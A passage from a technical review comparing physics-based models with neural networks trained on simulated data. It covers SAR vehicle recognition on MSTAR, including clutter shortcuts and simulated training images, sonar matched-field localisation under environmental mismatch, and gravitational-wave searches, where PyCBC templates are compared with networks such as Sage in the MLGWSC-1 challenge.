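| DenseNet-121, 30% | 84.7 → 90.2 | 80.3 → 86.0 | 57.4 → 61.9 |
| DenseNet-121, 10% | 65.6 → 72.0 | 59.3 → 65.9 | 56.6 → 53.9 |
| A-ConvNet, 90% | 87.0 → 95.0 | 84.5 → 93.0 | 57.2 → 57.9 |
| A-ConvNet, 50% | 92.5 → 93.1 | 88.9 → 89.1 | 62.8 → 59.1 |
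| A-ConvNet, 10% | 72.0 → 76.1 | 64.8 → 69.6 | 52.7 → 53.2 |

The features helped most when there was little training data and the test data resembled it. When the depression angle changed, most differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The main exception was DenseNet, which gained 4.5 points with 30% of the images. A-ConvNet gained eight points with 90% of the images, but its training was evidently unstable, because without the features it did worse with 90% of the images than with 50%.

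The scattering features seem to have acted like extra training data. DenseNet with the features and 50% of the images scored 95.3% in distribution, and 92.0% and 61.8% under the two shifts. Without the features but with 90% of the images, it scored 95.4%, 91.7% and 60.4%. In-distribution accuracy was nearly the same, and the differences under the two shifts were within the variation between runs. Needing fewer images is useful when they are expensive, but it is not effective robustness.

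Much of the benefit also appears without the scattering model. As a control, Huang and colleagues grouped the pixels by brightness and position instead of fitting scattering centres. With 10% of the images, this raised DenseNet's accuracy on the same vehicles from 65.6% to 70.1%, a gain about 70% as large as the full model's. With 90% of the images and a changed depression angle, the control reached 63.1%, slightly more than the full model. Dividing the target into parts may therefore matter more than the physics used to divide it.

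Other ways of using the scattering centres gave mixed results. With 10% of the images, one earlier hybrid scored 57.8% on the same vehicles and another 75.9%, compared with 72.0% for the purely learned A-ConvNet. Huang and colleagues reimplemented these hybrids because no code was public. They report that the best version of their method outscored the next-best method by 7.5 points with 10% of the images and a changed depression angle. But that version uses a different underlying network, MS-Net, so the lead may not come from the scattering features.

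More accurate scattering parameters may help. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) reports a method that learns to estimate them from as few as five simulated images per class. On measured images, several recognition networks did better with these estimates than with those from orthogonal matching pursuit. This comparison doesn't show whether either set of estimates is better than using no scattering features.

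### Clutter that reveals the class

MSTAR also has a strong shortcut feature in the ground around the vehicle, called clutter. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that all the images of one class often come from the same place, so the clutter can reveal the class. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames was 73.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

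Several groups have independently found that networks rely on background clutter. Shaya cites studies from 2004 and 2005 that warned about this, and a later one in which removing the clutter from test images reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, attribute the reliance partly to similar clutter textures in the training and test sets. However, a network can recognise targets accurately without the surrounding clutter. Shaya's network reached 98.5% when trained on images that were blank outside a square around the vehicle.

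A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. In one of its official tests, models train on two simple scenes and are tested on three cluttered ones. Shaya used it to compare ConvNeXt, which learned from photographs before its radar training, with SARATR-X, a large network that learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
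|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| ConvNeXt, background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| ConvNeXt, vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| SARATR-X, full image | 99.1% | 91.3% | 16.8% |
| SARATR-X, background only | 79.2% | 67.5% | 6.0% |
| SARATR-X, vehicle only | – | – | 26.1% |

Pretraining on radar images did not remove the background shortcut. SARATR-X, which was pretrained this way, was about as accurate as ConvNeXt on full images but got more information from the background. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of images teaches a network to model terrain, but has not tested this. It is uncertain which network does better in new scenes, because SARATR-X scores higher on the dataset's own benchmark (19.5%, against 16.5% for ConvNeXt), though both do poorly.

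Blanking the background raised ConvNeXt's accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, but that accuracy was still far below the 94.7% the same vehicle-only network reached on held-out images from its training scenes. The unmasked square includes some ground next to the vehicle, and the ground also affects the vehicle's own echo, so a mask can't remove everything that changes with the scene.

Shaya also measured the effect of depression angle, keeping the number of training images constant. ConvNeXt trained on a single angle was 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Training on angles either side of the test angle hardly helped. In tests at 45 degrees, accuracy was 71.0% after training at 30 degrees and 71.3% after training at both 30 and 60 degrees. The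 network apparently did not combine the two views into a three-dimensional model of the vehicle that would predict the view between them.

Adding training images at the test angle for most vehicle classes reduced accuracy on the rest from 22.4% to 9.0% at a gap of 45 degrees, because the network assigned most images of the remaining classes to the classes it had seen at that angle. A simulator could in principle supply the missing angles for every class.

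### From simulated to measured images

SAMPLE, the usual dataset for testing simulated training images, pairs about 1,300 measured images with simulated ones. It covers ten classes seen from compass directions between 10 and 80 degrees (*Soft Segmented Randomization*, 2024). Camus and colleagues report that earlier researchers trained networks on the simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones, but that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

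SAMPLE makes the task easier than it would be in practice. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE's creators simulated the same individual vehicles that had been measured, then shifted the measured images so that each target lined up with its simulated counterpart. A new image of an unknown vehicle can't be aligned this way because it has no matching simulation.

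Camus and colleagues used a harder set-up, in which they downloaded one 3D model per MSTAR class from the internet, assigned generic materials to its surfaces and did not adjust it to match the measurements. Salsa produced 21,600 images from these models in under ten minutes on one graphics card. Networks trained only on them reached 86% on measured MSTAR images.

They then studied the effect of the ground. A radar pulse can bounce from the ground onto the vehicle and back to the antenna, and a smooth surface sends this echo into a much narrower range of directions than a rough one. When the training images did not account for variation in ground surfaces, accuracy fell by more than 4%. Here the simulation misspecified the surroundings rather than the target. Training on 648,000 images covering 30 kinds of ground raised accuracy to 87%.

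Adding a different simulator helped about as much. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) paired Salsa with MOCEM, which searches the vehicle model for shapes with known echoes, such as corners, and calculates each echo from an equation. Training on images from both gave almost 88% accuracy. The two programs make different approximations, so a network trained on both should be less likely to rely on the errors of either.

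These results improve on earlier work that trained on MOCEM images alone and reached almost 71% on MSTAR, but the simulator's physics is only one reason. The training method behind the 86% also randomises the noise, resolution, background and position of the target, adds small adversarial changes, and averages the predictions of five networks over 20 shifted copies of each test image. Without a test of each part, one cannot tell how much the more detailed simulation contributed.

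The 12-point gap between 87% and the 99% reached by networks trained on measured images reflects background clutter as well as simulation error. The clutter in MSTAR reveals the class, but simulated ground does not contain it, so networks trained on simulated images cannot use that shortcut. This probably explains little of the gap, because the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5%. The figures also need independent confirmation, since most of the researchers work for the company that develops the simulators and have tested several versions of their method on the same public images.

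### When the assumed sea is wrong

Sonar supplies a long record of what happens when a physical decision rule uses the wrong environment. In matched-field processing, a line of underwater microphones records a sound, and a propagation model predicts what they would record for each possible position of the source. With $p(m)$ for the predicted pressures at position $m$ and $d$ for the measured ones, the program picks the position with the largest

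$$P(m)=\frac{|p(m)^*d|}{\lVert p(m)\rVert}$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Dividing by the length of $p(m)$ makes only the pattern across the microphones count, and not its strength. This is render-and-compare with sound, and it depends on the assumed water depth, seabed and speed of sound.

The seabed matters because sound in shallow water reflects off it repeatedly. The sound travels as several modes, patterns that move at slightly different speeds, and their interference changes with distance. With two modes, the interference depends on $\Delta k\,r$, where $r$ is the distance and $\Delta k$ is the difference between their wavenumbers. If the model assumes the wrong seabed and its $\Delta k$ is therefore 1% too small, a source at 10 km produces the interference that the model predicts for 10.1 km. The program then places the source 100 m too far away, and the error can't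 be detected from the quality of the match, which is perfect.

With more modes, the errors usually differ between modes, so no single position corrects them all. The match is then both weaker and in the wrong place. Smith and Akundi (1994), in *An analysis of mismatch induced range localization error in conventional matched-field processing*, attribute both the error in distance and the loss of signal to modes drifting out of step.

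*Sensitivity of the matched-field source localization technique in shallow water to mismatch* (Del Balzo, Feuillade and Rowe, 1986) examined errors in the sound speed, density and attenuation of the sediment, and stressed that accurate localisation needs a realistic model of the seabed. *Simulations and efficient prediction of matched-field processing degradation from mismatch* (Ozard, Yeremy and Price) simulated Pacific and Arctic shallow water and found that ordinary uncertainties in depth and sediment measurements caused substantial losses in both detection and localisation.

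Some wrong assumptions do little harm. *Influence of Sound Speed Profile on Source Localization at Different Depths* (2017) reports simulations and experiments in which errors in the assumed sound speed at each depth hardly affected the localisation of sources above the thermocline, the layer where temperature falls quickly with depth. As with haze in the two-pixel example, the effect of an error depends on whether it resembles a change in the quantity of interest.

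### Training on simulated echoes

A network trained on simulated sound might tolerate such errors better than a classifier that compares recordings directly with the same simulations. Frederick, Villar and Michalopoulou (2020), in *Seabed Classification using Physics-based Modeling and Machine Learning*, tested this on a related task, classifying the top layer of the seabed as clay, silt, sand or gravel. They simulated a 400 Hz tone received by 20 microphones 10 km away, with one typical sound speed and attenuation for each sediment. The matched-field classifier compared each recording with the four predicted signals, while the learned classifiers trained on 4,000 noisy copies of those signals. Both kinds were then tested on seabeds with slightly different properties.

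The learned classifiers did better at most noise levels. Both kinds of classifier used the same four simulations, so the study directly compares physics in the decision rule with physics in the training data, but it puts matched-field processing at a disadvantage. Frederick and colleagues explain that matched-field inversion normally tries many values of the unknown seabed properties and keeps the best. Their matched-field classifier tried only one per sediment, so it was closer to template matching. It also ignored the signal's overall strength and phase, which the learned classifiers may have been able to use.

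Their second experiment shows how narrow the range of a simulation can be. They simulated 15 kHz echoes from a rough, two-layer seabed whose top layer was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 m thick. They trained several networks on 80,000 of these echoes and simpler classifiers on 20,000. The test echoes came from new rough surfaces and had added noise. For the last column, the top layer's thickness also changed, to 0.253, 0.504, 0.725 or 1.004 m.

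| Classifier | Validation, no noise | New surface and noise | Thickness also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-1D | 89.0% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| GoogleNet-1D | 86.0% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| ResNet50-1D | 89.6% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| CNN-4, a small network | 92.4% | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| Support vector machine | 77.3% | 76.6% | 56.6% |

Guessing would give 25%, so two of the networks with the highest validation accuracy learned nothing that still worked after the change. AlexNet-1D handled the noise and the new surface, but its accuracy fell 31 points when the thickness changed by at most 2.5 cm. At 15 kHz the wavelength in the sediment is roughly 10 cm, so a 2.5 cm change in thickness alters the round trip through the layer by about half a wavelength and reverses the interference between the echoes from its two surfaces.

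Frederick and colleagues did not try the obvious remedy of simulating many thicknesses instead of four, although a wider range of pendulum speeds had improved the hybrid models. They also tested on simulated echoes, so even the 89.7% applies only where the simulator's equations hold.

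## Gravitational-wave detection: a blind comparison of physical templates and networks

Developers of radar classifiers know the MSTAR test images in advance, and the seabed classifiers were tested only on simulated echoes. By contrast, entrants in a gravitational-wave comparison did not have the final test data. The signals were simulated, but some of the noise came from real detectors.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time. Nearly all those detected so far come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge, producing a chirp whose frequency and strength rise until the merger. General relativity predicts the shape of the chirp from the masses, spins and orbit of the two objects. Nobody has a comparable theory of the detector noise, which is usually far stronger than the signal, drifts over months and contains short bursts of unknown origin. A search program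 classifies each stretch of data as either noise alone or noise plus a chirp. Physics therefore describes the difference between the two classes, the chirp, very well, but describes the noise poorly.

### The matched filter

The standard search method, the matched filter, correlates the data with a predicted waveform, called a template. Write the data as $s=Ah+n$, where $h$ is the template, $A$ an unknown amplitude and $n$ the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and its properties stay constant, the spectrum $S_n(f)$, the noise power at each frequency, describes it completely. The probability of a noise recording $n$ is then proportional to $e^{-(n|n)/2}$, with the inner product

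$$(a|b)=4\,\mathrm{Re}\int_0^\infty\frac{\tilde a(f)\,\tilde b^*(f)}{S_n(f)}\,df$$

where the tilde denotes the Fourier transform. If the data contain the signal, the noise is $s-Ah$, and otherwise it is $s$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is therefore

$$\ln\frac{p(s\mid\text{signal})}{p(s\mid\text{noise})}=A\,(s|h)-\tfrac12A^2(h|h)$$

This is largest at $\hat A=(s|h)/(h|h)$, which has the same form as the best brightness in the two-pixel example. Substituting it gives $\rho^2/2$, where

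$$\rho=\frac{(s|h)}{\sqrt{(h|h)}}$$

is the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing by $S_n(f)$ gives little weight to noisy frequencies. Suppose a signal has strength 1 in each of two frequency bands, and the noise variance is 1 in one band and 100 in the other. Adding the bands equally gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, while weighting each by the inverse of its noise variance gives 1.0.

For a waveform of known shape in Gaussian noise with a known, constant spectrum, no test finds more signals than the matched filter at the same rate of false alarms. But the masses and spins are unknown, so a search computes $\rho$ at every moment for a whole bank of templates and keeps the largest value. Like render-and-compare, this relies on the single best fit, so it is only approximately optimal. Signals that fall between templates also lose some of their $\rho$. *Deep learning search for gravitational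 waves from compact binary coalescence* (Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi, 2026) spaces its templates closely enough to keep this loss to at most 3%. A 3% loss reduces the distance at which the search can detect a merger by 3%, and the volume it covers by about 9%.

### Noise bursts

Real detectors also produce glitches, short bursts that the Gaussian model does not allow for. The main comparison uses a month of noise from LIGO's two detectors in the United States. *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (Nagarajan and Messenger, 2025) reports 16,531 glitches at the Hanford detector in that month, about one every 157 seconds, and 28,739 at the Livingston detector, about one every 90 seconds.

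A glitch can cause a false detection in the matched filter because $\rho$ measures only the part of the data that resembles the template. Suppose a glitch would reach a $\rho$ of 200 with a template of its own shape and has a 4% overlap with a black-hole template. Its $\rho$ with the black-hole template is then 8, the same as a fairly clear signal. In Gaussian noise, the chance that one template reaches 8 at a given moment is $e^{-32}$, or about one in $10^{14}$, so the formula strongly favours a signal. The chirp equations are correct here, but the model is misspecified because it describes the "noise alone" class wrongly.

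Template searches deal with this by adding tests that check the rest of the data. One common test splits the template into $N$ frequency bands that should contribute equally to $\rho$, and computes

$$\chi^2=N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\rho_i-\frac{\rho}{N}\right)^2$$

With $\rho=8$ and four bands, a real signal contributes about 2 in each band, and $\chi^2$ averages 3. A burst that contributes all 8 in one band has a $\chi^2$ of $4\times(6^2+3\times2^2)=192$. The search lowers the rank of candidates with a high $\chi^2$.

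PyCBC, the template search in the comparison, uses such tests and also checks that the arrival time, strength and phase in the two detectors fit a single source. It ranks the remaining candidates partly by how often noise produces similar ones, which it measures from the data. The physical method therefore also learns from data, although its waveforms come from theory.

### The 2022 challenge

*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) reports a challenge in which six search programs each analysed up to four datasets, with a month of test data per dataset. The real noise came from O3a, a LIGO observing run in 2019.

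| Dataset | Noise | Black-hole mergers added to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian, one known spectrum | 10–50 solar masses each, no spin, about 1 second long |
| 2 | Gaussian, an unknown spectrum measured in O3a | 7–50 solar masses, spins along the orbital axis, up to 20 seconds |
| 3 | Gaussian, spectrum changing between segments | As in 2, but with spins in any direction and weaker overtones |
| 4 | Real O3a noise | As in 3 |

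Two entries were established searches. PyCBC used templates, and cWB looked for excess power that appeared in both detectors, without assuming a particular waveform. The other four were neural networks trained on simulated chirps added to noise. General relativity therefore influenced the networks through their training data, whereas PyCBC used it directly in its decision rule. One network, MFCNN, also had 25 templates built into its first layer.

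Schäfer and colleagues ran each program once on noise alone, to measure how often it raised a false alarm at each threshold, and once on the same noise with signals added, to count how many it found. From these results they calculated the sensitive distance, the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the space in which the program can detect mergers. The table gives this distance in megaparsecs (one is 3.26 million light years) at a rate of one false alarm a month.

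| Program | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 2,492 | 1,544 | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB | – | – | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena (network) | 2,363 | 1,455 | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh (network) | 2,116 | 1,242 | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| MFCNN (network) | 779 | 449 | 356 | 650 |
| CNN-Coinc (network) | 1,002 | 374 | 402 | 0 |

The best network could detect mergers out to 95% of PyCBC's distance in the ideal noise of the first dataset, and about 70% in real noise. The number of detectable mergers grows with the cube of the distance, so for every 100 mergers that PyCBC could detect, the best network could detect about 86 in ideal noise ($0.95^3\approx0.86$) and 34 in real noise ($0.70^3\approx0.34$).

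These two figures belong to different networks. The Jena network, which came close to PyCBC in simulated noise, found no signals in real noise at this false-alarm rate, or even at ten false alarms a month. At least about ten noise events must therefore have scored higher than every signal. The Virgo-AUTh network declined much less, from 79% of PyCBC's distance on dataset 3 to 71% on dataset 4. These two datasets contain the same kinds of signal, so comparing them isolates the effect of real noise.

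Some networks did better than PyCBC when the threshold was low enough to allow more than about 200 false alarms a month. In simulated noise at these thresholds, the Jena network reached up to 2.5% farther than PyCBC, and MFCNN up to 15% farther. Schäfer and colleagues could not explain MFCNN's lead, and the network's sensitivity dropped sharply when they counted its false alarms in the data that contained signals. At such low thresholds, some noise events fall close enough to a signal by chance to count as detections. These leads have little practical value because working searches send alerts only at thresholds that allow about one false alarm a month or fewer.

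### Was the loss in real noise due to distribution shift?

All four network teams optimised their programs for dataset 4, which contains real noise, so simulated noise was the distribution shift for them. The Jena network still did well on simulated noise and failed on real noise, because the simulated noise is Gaussian and easier to handle without glitches. Its failure shows that a network can have trouble with glitches even when its training data contain them.

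The Virgo-AUTh team tested a shift in the other direction. A network trained only on dataset 2 also worked well on datasets 1 and 3, but less well on dataset 4, which contains real noise. When trained on dataset 4, it worked well on all four. Accurate chirps therefore did not fully prepare a network trained on simulated Gaussian noise for real noise.

The cWB entry also included a learned part, a set of decision trees that help separate signals from noise. Its developers reused trees from an earlier analysis with different noise and signals, and cWB still reached 79% of PyCBC's distance on dataset 3 and 80% on dataset 4. The trees may have transferred because they use measures such as how well the two detectors agree, which has the same physical meaning in any observing run. But the developers also thought the new noise was quieter than the noise in the earlier analysis, so the shift may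 have made the task easier.

PyCBC's templates were slightly wrong for datasets 3 and 4 because they left out overtones and precession, the orbital wobble caused by tilted spins. Schäfer and colleagues asked whether networks would gain an advantage from learning these effects, but found no substantial evidence that they did. Most of the signals were too short for the effects to matter much.

The challenge was less blind than it was designed to be. Schäfer and colleagues generated the final test data after the deadline, partly because some of them had entered programs themselves. But the PyCBC and MFCNN teams each found a serious flaw in their entries and submitted corrected versions late. The cWB results also arrived late, though the group said it had not tuned its program to the test. The real noise came from 81 days of recordings that all entrants could download, so a network may have trained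 on some of the noise it was tested on. That would have favoured the networks, which makes their losses in real noise more convincing.

The test also covered only part of a real search, since about 1% of the templates in a full PyCBC search lie in this mass range. The networks processed between one and four seconds of data at a time and tended to miss longer chirps. This would be a bigger problem for neutron stars, whose signals last much longer. The networks' main advantage is speed. The Jena network analysed a month of data in about an hour on one graphics card, while PyCBC took roughly 43 hours on 16 processor cores.

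### Sage

Nagarajan and Messenger attribute much of the networks' disadvantage to how people had trained and evaluated them. They list eleven sources of bias and try to correct them in a new network search called Sage. The table gives some of the main changes.

| Problem in earlier networks | Change in Sage |
|---|---|
| Short windows cut off the start of long chirps | Windows of 12 seconds |
| The training set repeats a limited number of chirps | New chirps generated throughout training |
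| The training noise has too little variety | About 160 days of noise, with the two detectors' recordings paired at random |
| Some training signals are too weak to tell from noise | No training signals with an expected $\rho$ below 5 |
| Long chirps are harder to learn than short ones | Layers that work on several time scales |

Several of the changes use knowledge of the physics. For example, a 12-second window has 24,576 samples per detector, which makes it hard for a network to connect its beginning and end. But the theory gives the highest frequency that a chirp can have at each moment before the merger. Sage therefore keeps only 128 samples a second where the frequencies are low and 2,048 around the merger. Sage also has to estimate the time of the merger and the chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that mainly determines how fast the frequency rises:

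$$\mathcal M_c=\frac{(m_1m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}$$

These estimates are there mainly to help the network learn what a chirp looks like.

The chirp mass also affects the scoring. A light pair of black holes gives a weaker signal, so the challenge placed light pairs closer to Earth, to make enough of them detectable. To correct for this, the sensitive volume weights each detection by $\mathcal M_c^{5/2}$. Two black holes of 30 solar masses have three times the chirp mass of two with 10, so finding the heavier pair counts as much as finding almost 16 of the lighter ones. A network that ignores light pairs can therefore have a large sensitive distance. Nagarajan and Messenger also counted the signals each search found in the real noise of dataset 4. (AresGW is a later search by the Virgo-AUTh team, and the distance for PyCBC differs slightly from the one in the challenge.)

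| Search | Distance, 1 false alarm a month | Signals found, 1 a month | Signals found, 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 1,539 | 3,857 | 4,364 |
| AresGW | 1,574 | 2,893 | 3,878 |
| Sage, with noise spectra from the test month | 1,638 | 4,290 | 4,760 |
| Sage, without them | 1,553 | 3,306 | 4,731 |
| Sage, with them and more training on long chirps | 1,519 | 3,341 | 4,280 |

AresGW has a slightly larger sensitive distance than PyCBC, but it found 25% fewer signals. The best version of Sage found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC, the result Nagarajan and Messenger emphasise. Sage and PyCBC found 3,344 signals in common, while Sage found 946 that PyCBC missed and PyCBC found 513 that Sage missed.

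Nagarajan and Messenger removed parts of Sage to see which ones mattered. Sage detected considerably fewer signals when they reduced the variety of chirps and noise in its training data, or when they replaced its layers with a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-152, slightly larger than Sage, did even worse. Removing the estimates of mass and time from the ResNet-50 version lowered its performance further. The gain therefore seems to require both the varied training data and the special layers. However, some experiments changed several things at once, and the study does not give a separate figure for each of the eleven biases.

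The best version of Sage still misses some light pairs that PyCBC finds, because it was trained on masses drawn evenly between 7 and 50 solar masses, which produces few long chirps. Shifting the second half of training towards long chirps reduced this bias, but Sage then became worse at rejecting noise and found 13% fewer signals than PyCBC.

Two choices in the comparison favour Sage. Nagarajan and Messenger tested the five versions of the network with the lowest validation losses and kept the one that found the most signals in the test data. They also trained Sage on masses drawn from the same distribution as the test signals, which gave it the right $p(z)$, whereas PyCBC's ranking assumed a different distribution. They acknowledge that adjusting PyCBC to the test distribution would probably help it. Some of the 11.2% may therefore come from these choices and not from better recognition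 of chirps.

### Unfamiliar noise spectra

The choice of noise spectra affects the result even more. During training, Sage sometimes "recolours" a stretch of noise, reshaping it to have a different spectrum. The best version took these spectra from the test month. The version that used only spectra from its training period found 3,306 signals, 14% fewer than PyCBC. This version is the better test of distribution shift, because some Hanford spectra in the test month had more noise power than any in the training data.

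Nagarajan and Messenger argue that the best version did better because its training spectra were more varied, not because they included those of the test month. To check this, they added the same chirp to many stretches of noise and compared the two versions' scores. The version with the extra spectra gave the chirp higher scores even in noise from the training period, where the other version should have done well. On test-month noise without the chirp, the two versions performed about equally well.

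This supports their explanation, but it measures typical scores. The number of detections at one false alarm a month depends instead on the month's one or two highest-scoring noise events. At ten false alarms a month, the versions with and without the extra spectra found 4,760 and 4,731 signals, both more than PyCBC. A few noise events may therefore account for most of the difference at the stricter threshold. A clearer experiment would add equally varied spectra from another period. Nagarajan and Messenger suggest something similar, generating artificial spectra with a normalising flow.

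Using spectra from the test month isn't necessarily unfair, because a template search also estimates $S_n(f)$ from the data it is searching. Estimating the spectrum needs no labels, and PyCBC needs no retraining to use it, since the spectrum is a separate term in the formula. Sage has to be retrained on noise with the new spectrum to benefit. That is possible when analysing old recordings, but a live search would first have to collect some new data before retraining. Nagarajan and Messenger propose one or two further passes through recoloured training data before each observing run.

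Claims of discovery usually require false-alarm rates far below one a month. PyCBC can estimate such rates with little computation by shifting one detector's candidates in time, so that any remaining coincidence must be due to noise. Sage analyses both detectors together, so it would have to process the data again for each shift. At 16 hours per month of data, measuring a rate of one false alarm in ten years would take about 80 days. The comparison in real noise therefore does not cover the much lower false-alarm rates for which template searches are designed.

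### Combining the filter with a network

A hybrid can keep the matched filter and replace the hand-built noise tests with a network. Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi computed $\rho$ over four seconds for each of 5,448 templates and stacked the results into an image with time on one axis and chirp mass on the other. A chirp matches neighbouring templates at slightly different times and produces a butterfly-shaped pattern, while a glitch produces a different pattern. A small ResNet then classified the image. The physics is in the network's input representation, as it was with the edge maps for photographs taken at night.

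Mobilia and colleagues tested the hybrid only on simulated noise. In Gaussian noise it found fewer signals than the plain filter. This is unsurprising, because the filter is close to optimal there and the network receives a compressed image with one pixel for about 340 values of $\rho$. When they added artificial glitches to 30% of the recordings, the hybrid beat the plain filter at low false-alarm rates and did about as well as the filter with the $\chi^2$ test.

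The hybrid had its largest advantage when the signals included effects missing from the templates, such as strongly elongated orbits, precession or two overlapping chirps. At a threshold where one noise window in 10,000 raises a false alarm, it found about 30% of these signals, compared with 13% for the filter with the $\chi^2$ test and 0.6% for the plain filter. An unusual signal doesn't divide its power among the frequency bands as the template predicts, so the $\chi^2$ test ranks it lower, as it does glitches. For elongated orbits, the filter found fewer signals with the test than without it at false-alarm probabilities above 2%. A check that makes the search more robust to errors in the noise model can make it less robust to errors in the signal model.

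However, the network had trained on simulated signals of all these kinds, while the template bank contained none of them. The result therefore shows that a network can learn from simulations to recognise signals that would otherwise require a larger bank. This may be useful because the computation needed for a template search grows in proportion to the number of templates. The result does not show that the network can handle physics absent from its training data.

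The threshold is also much looser than the challenge's. A month contains 648,000 four-second windows, so one false alarm per 10,000 windows is about 65 a month. The test set had about 12,000 noise windows, so roughly one of them determined the threshold. Mobilia and colleagues say the method still needs a test on real detector data, and the Jena network's results are a good reason to wait for that test.
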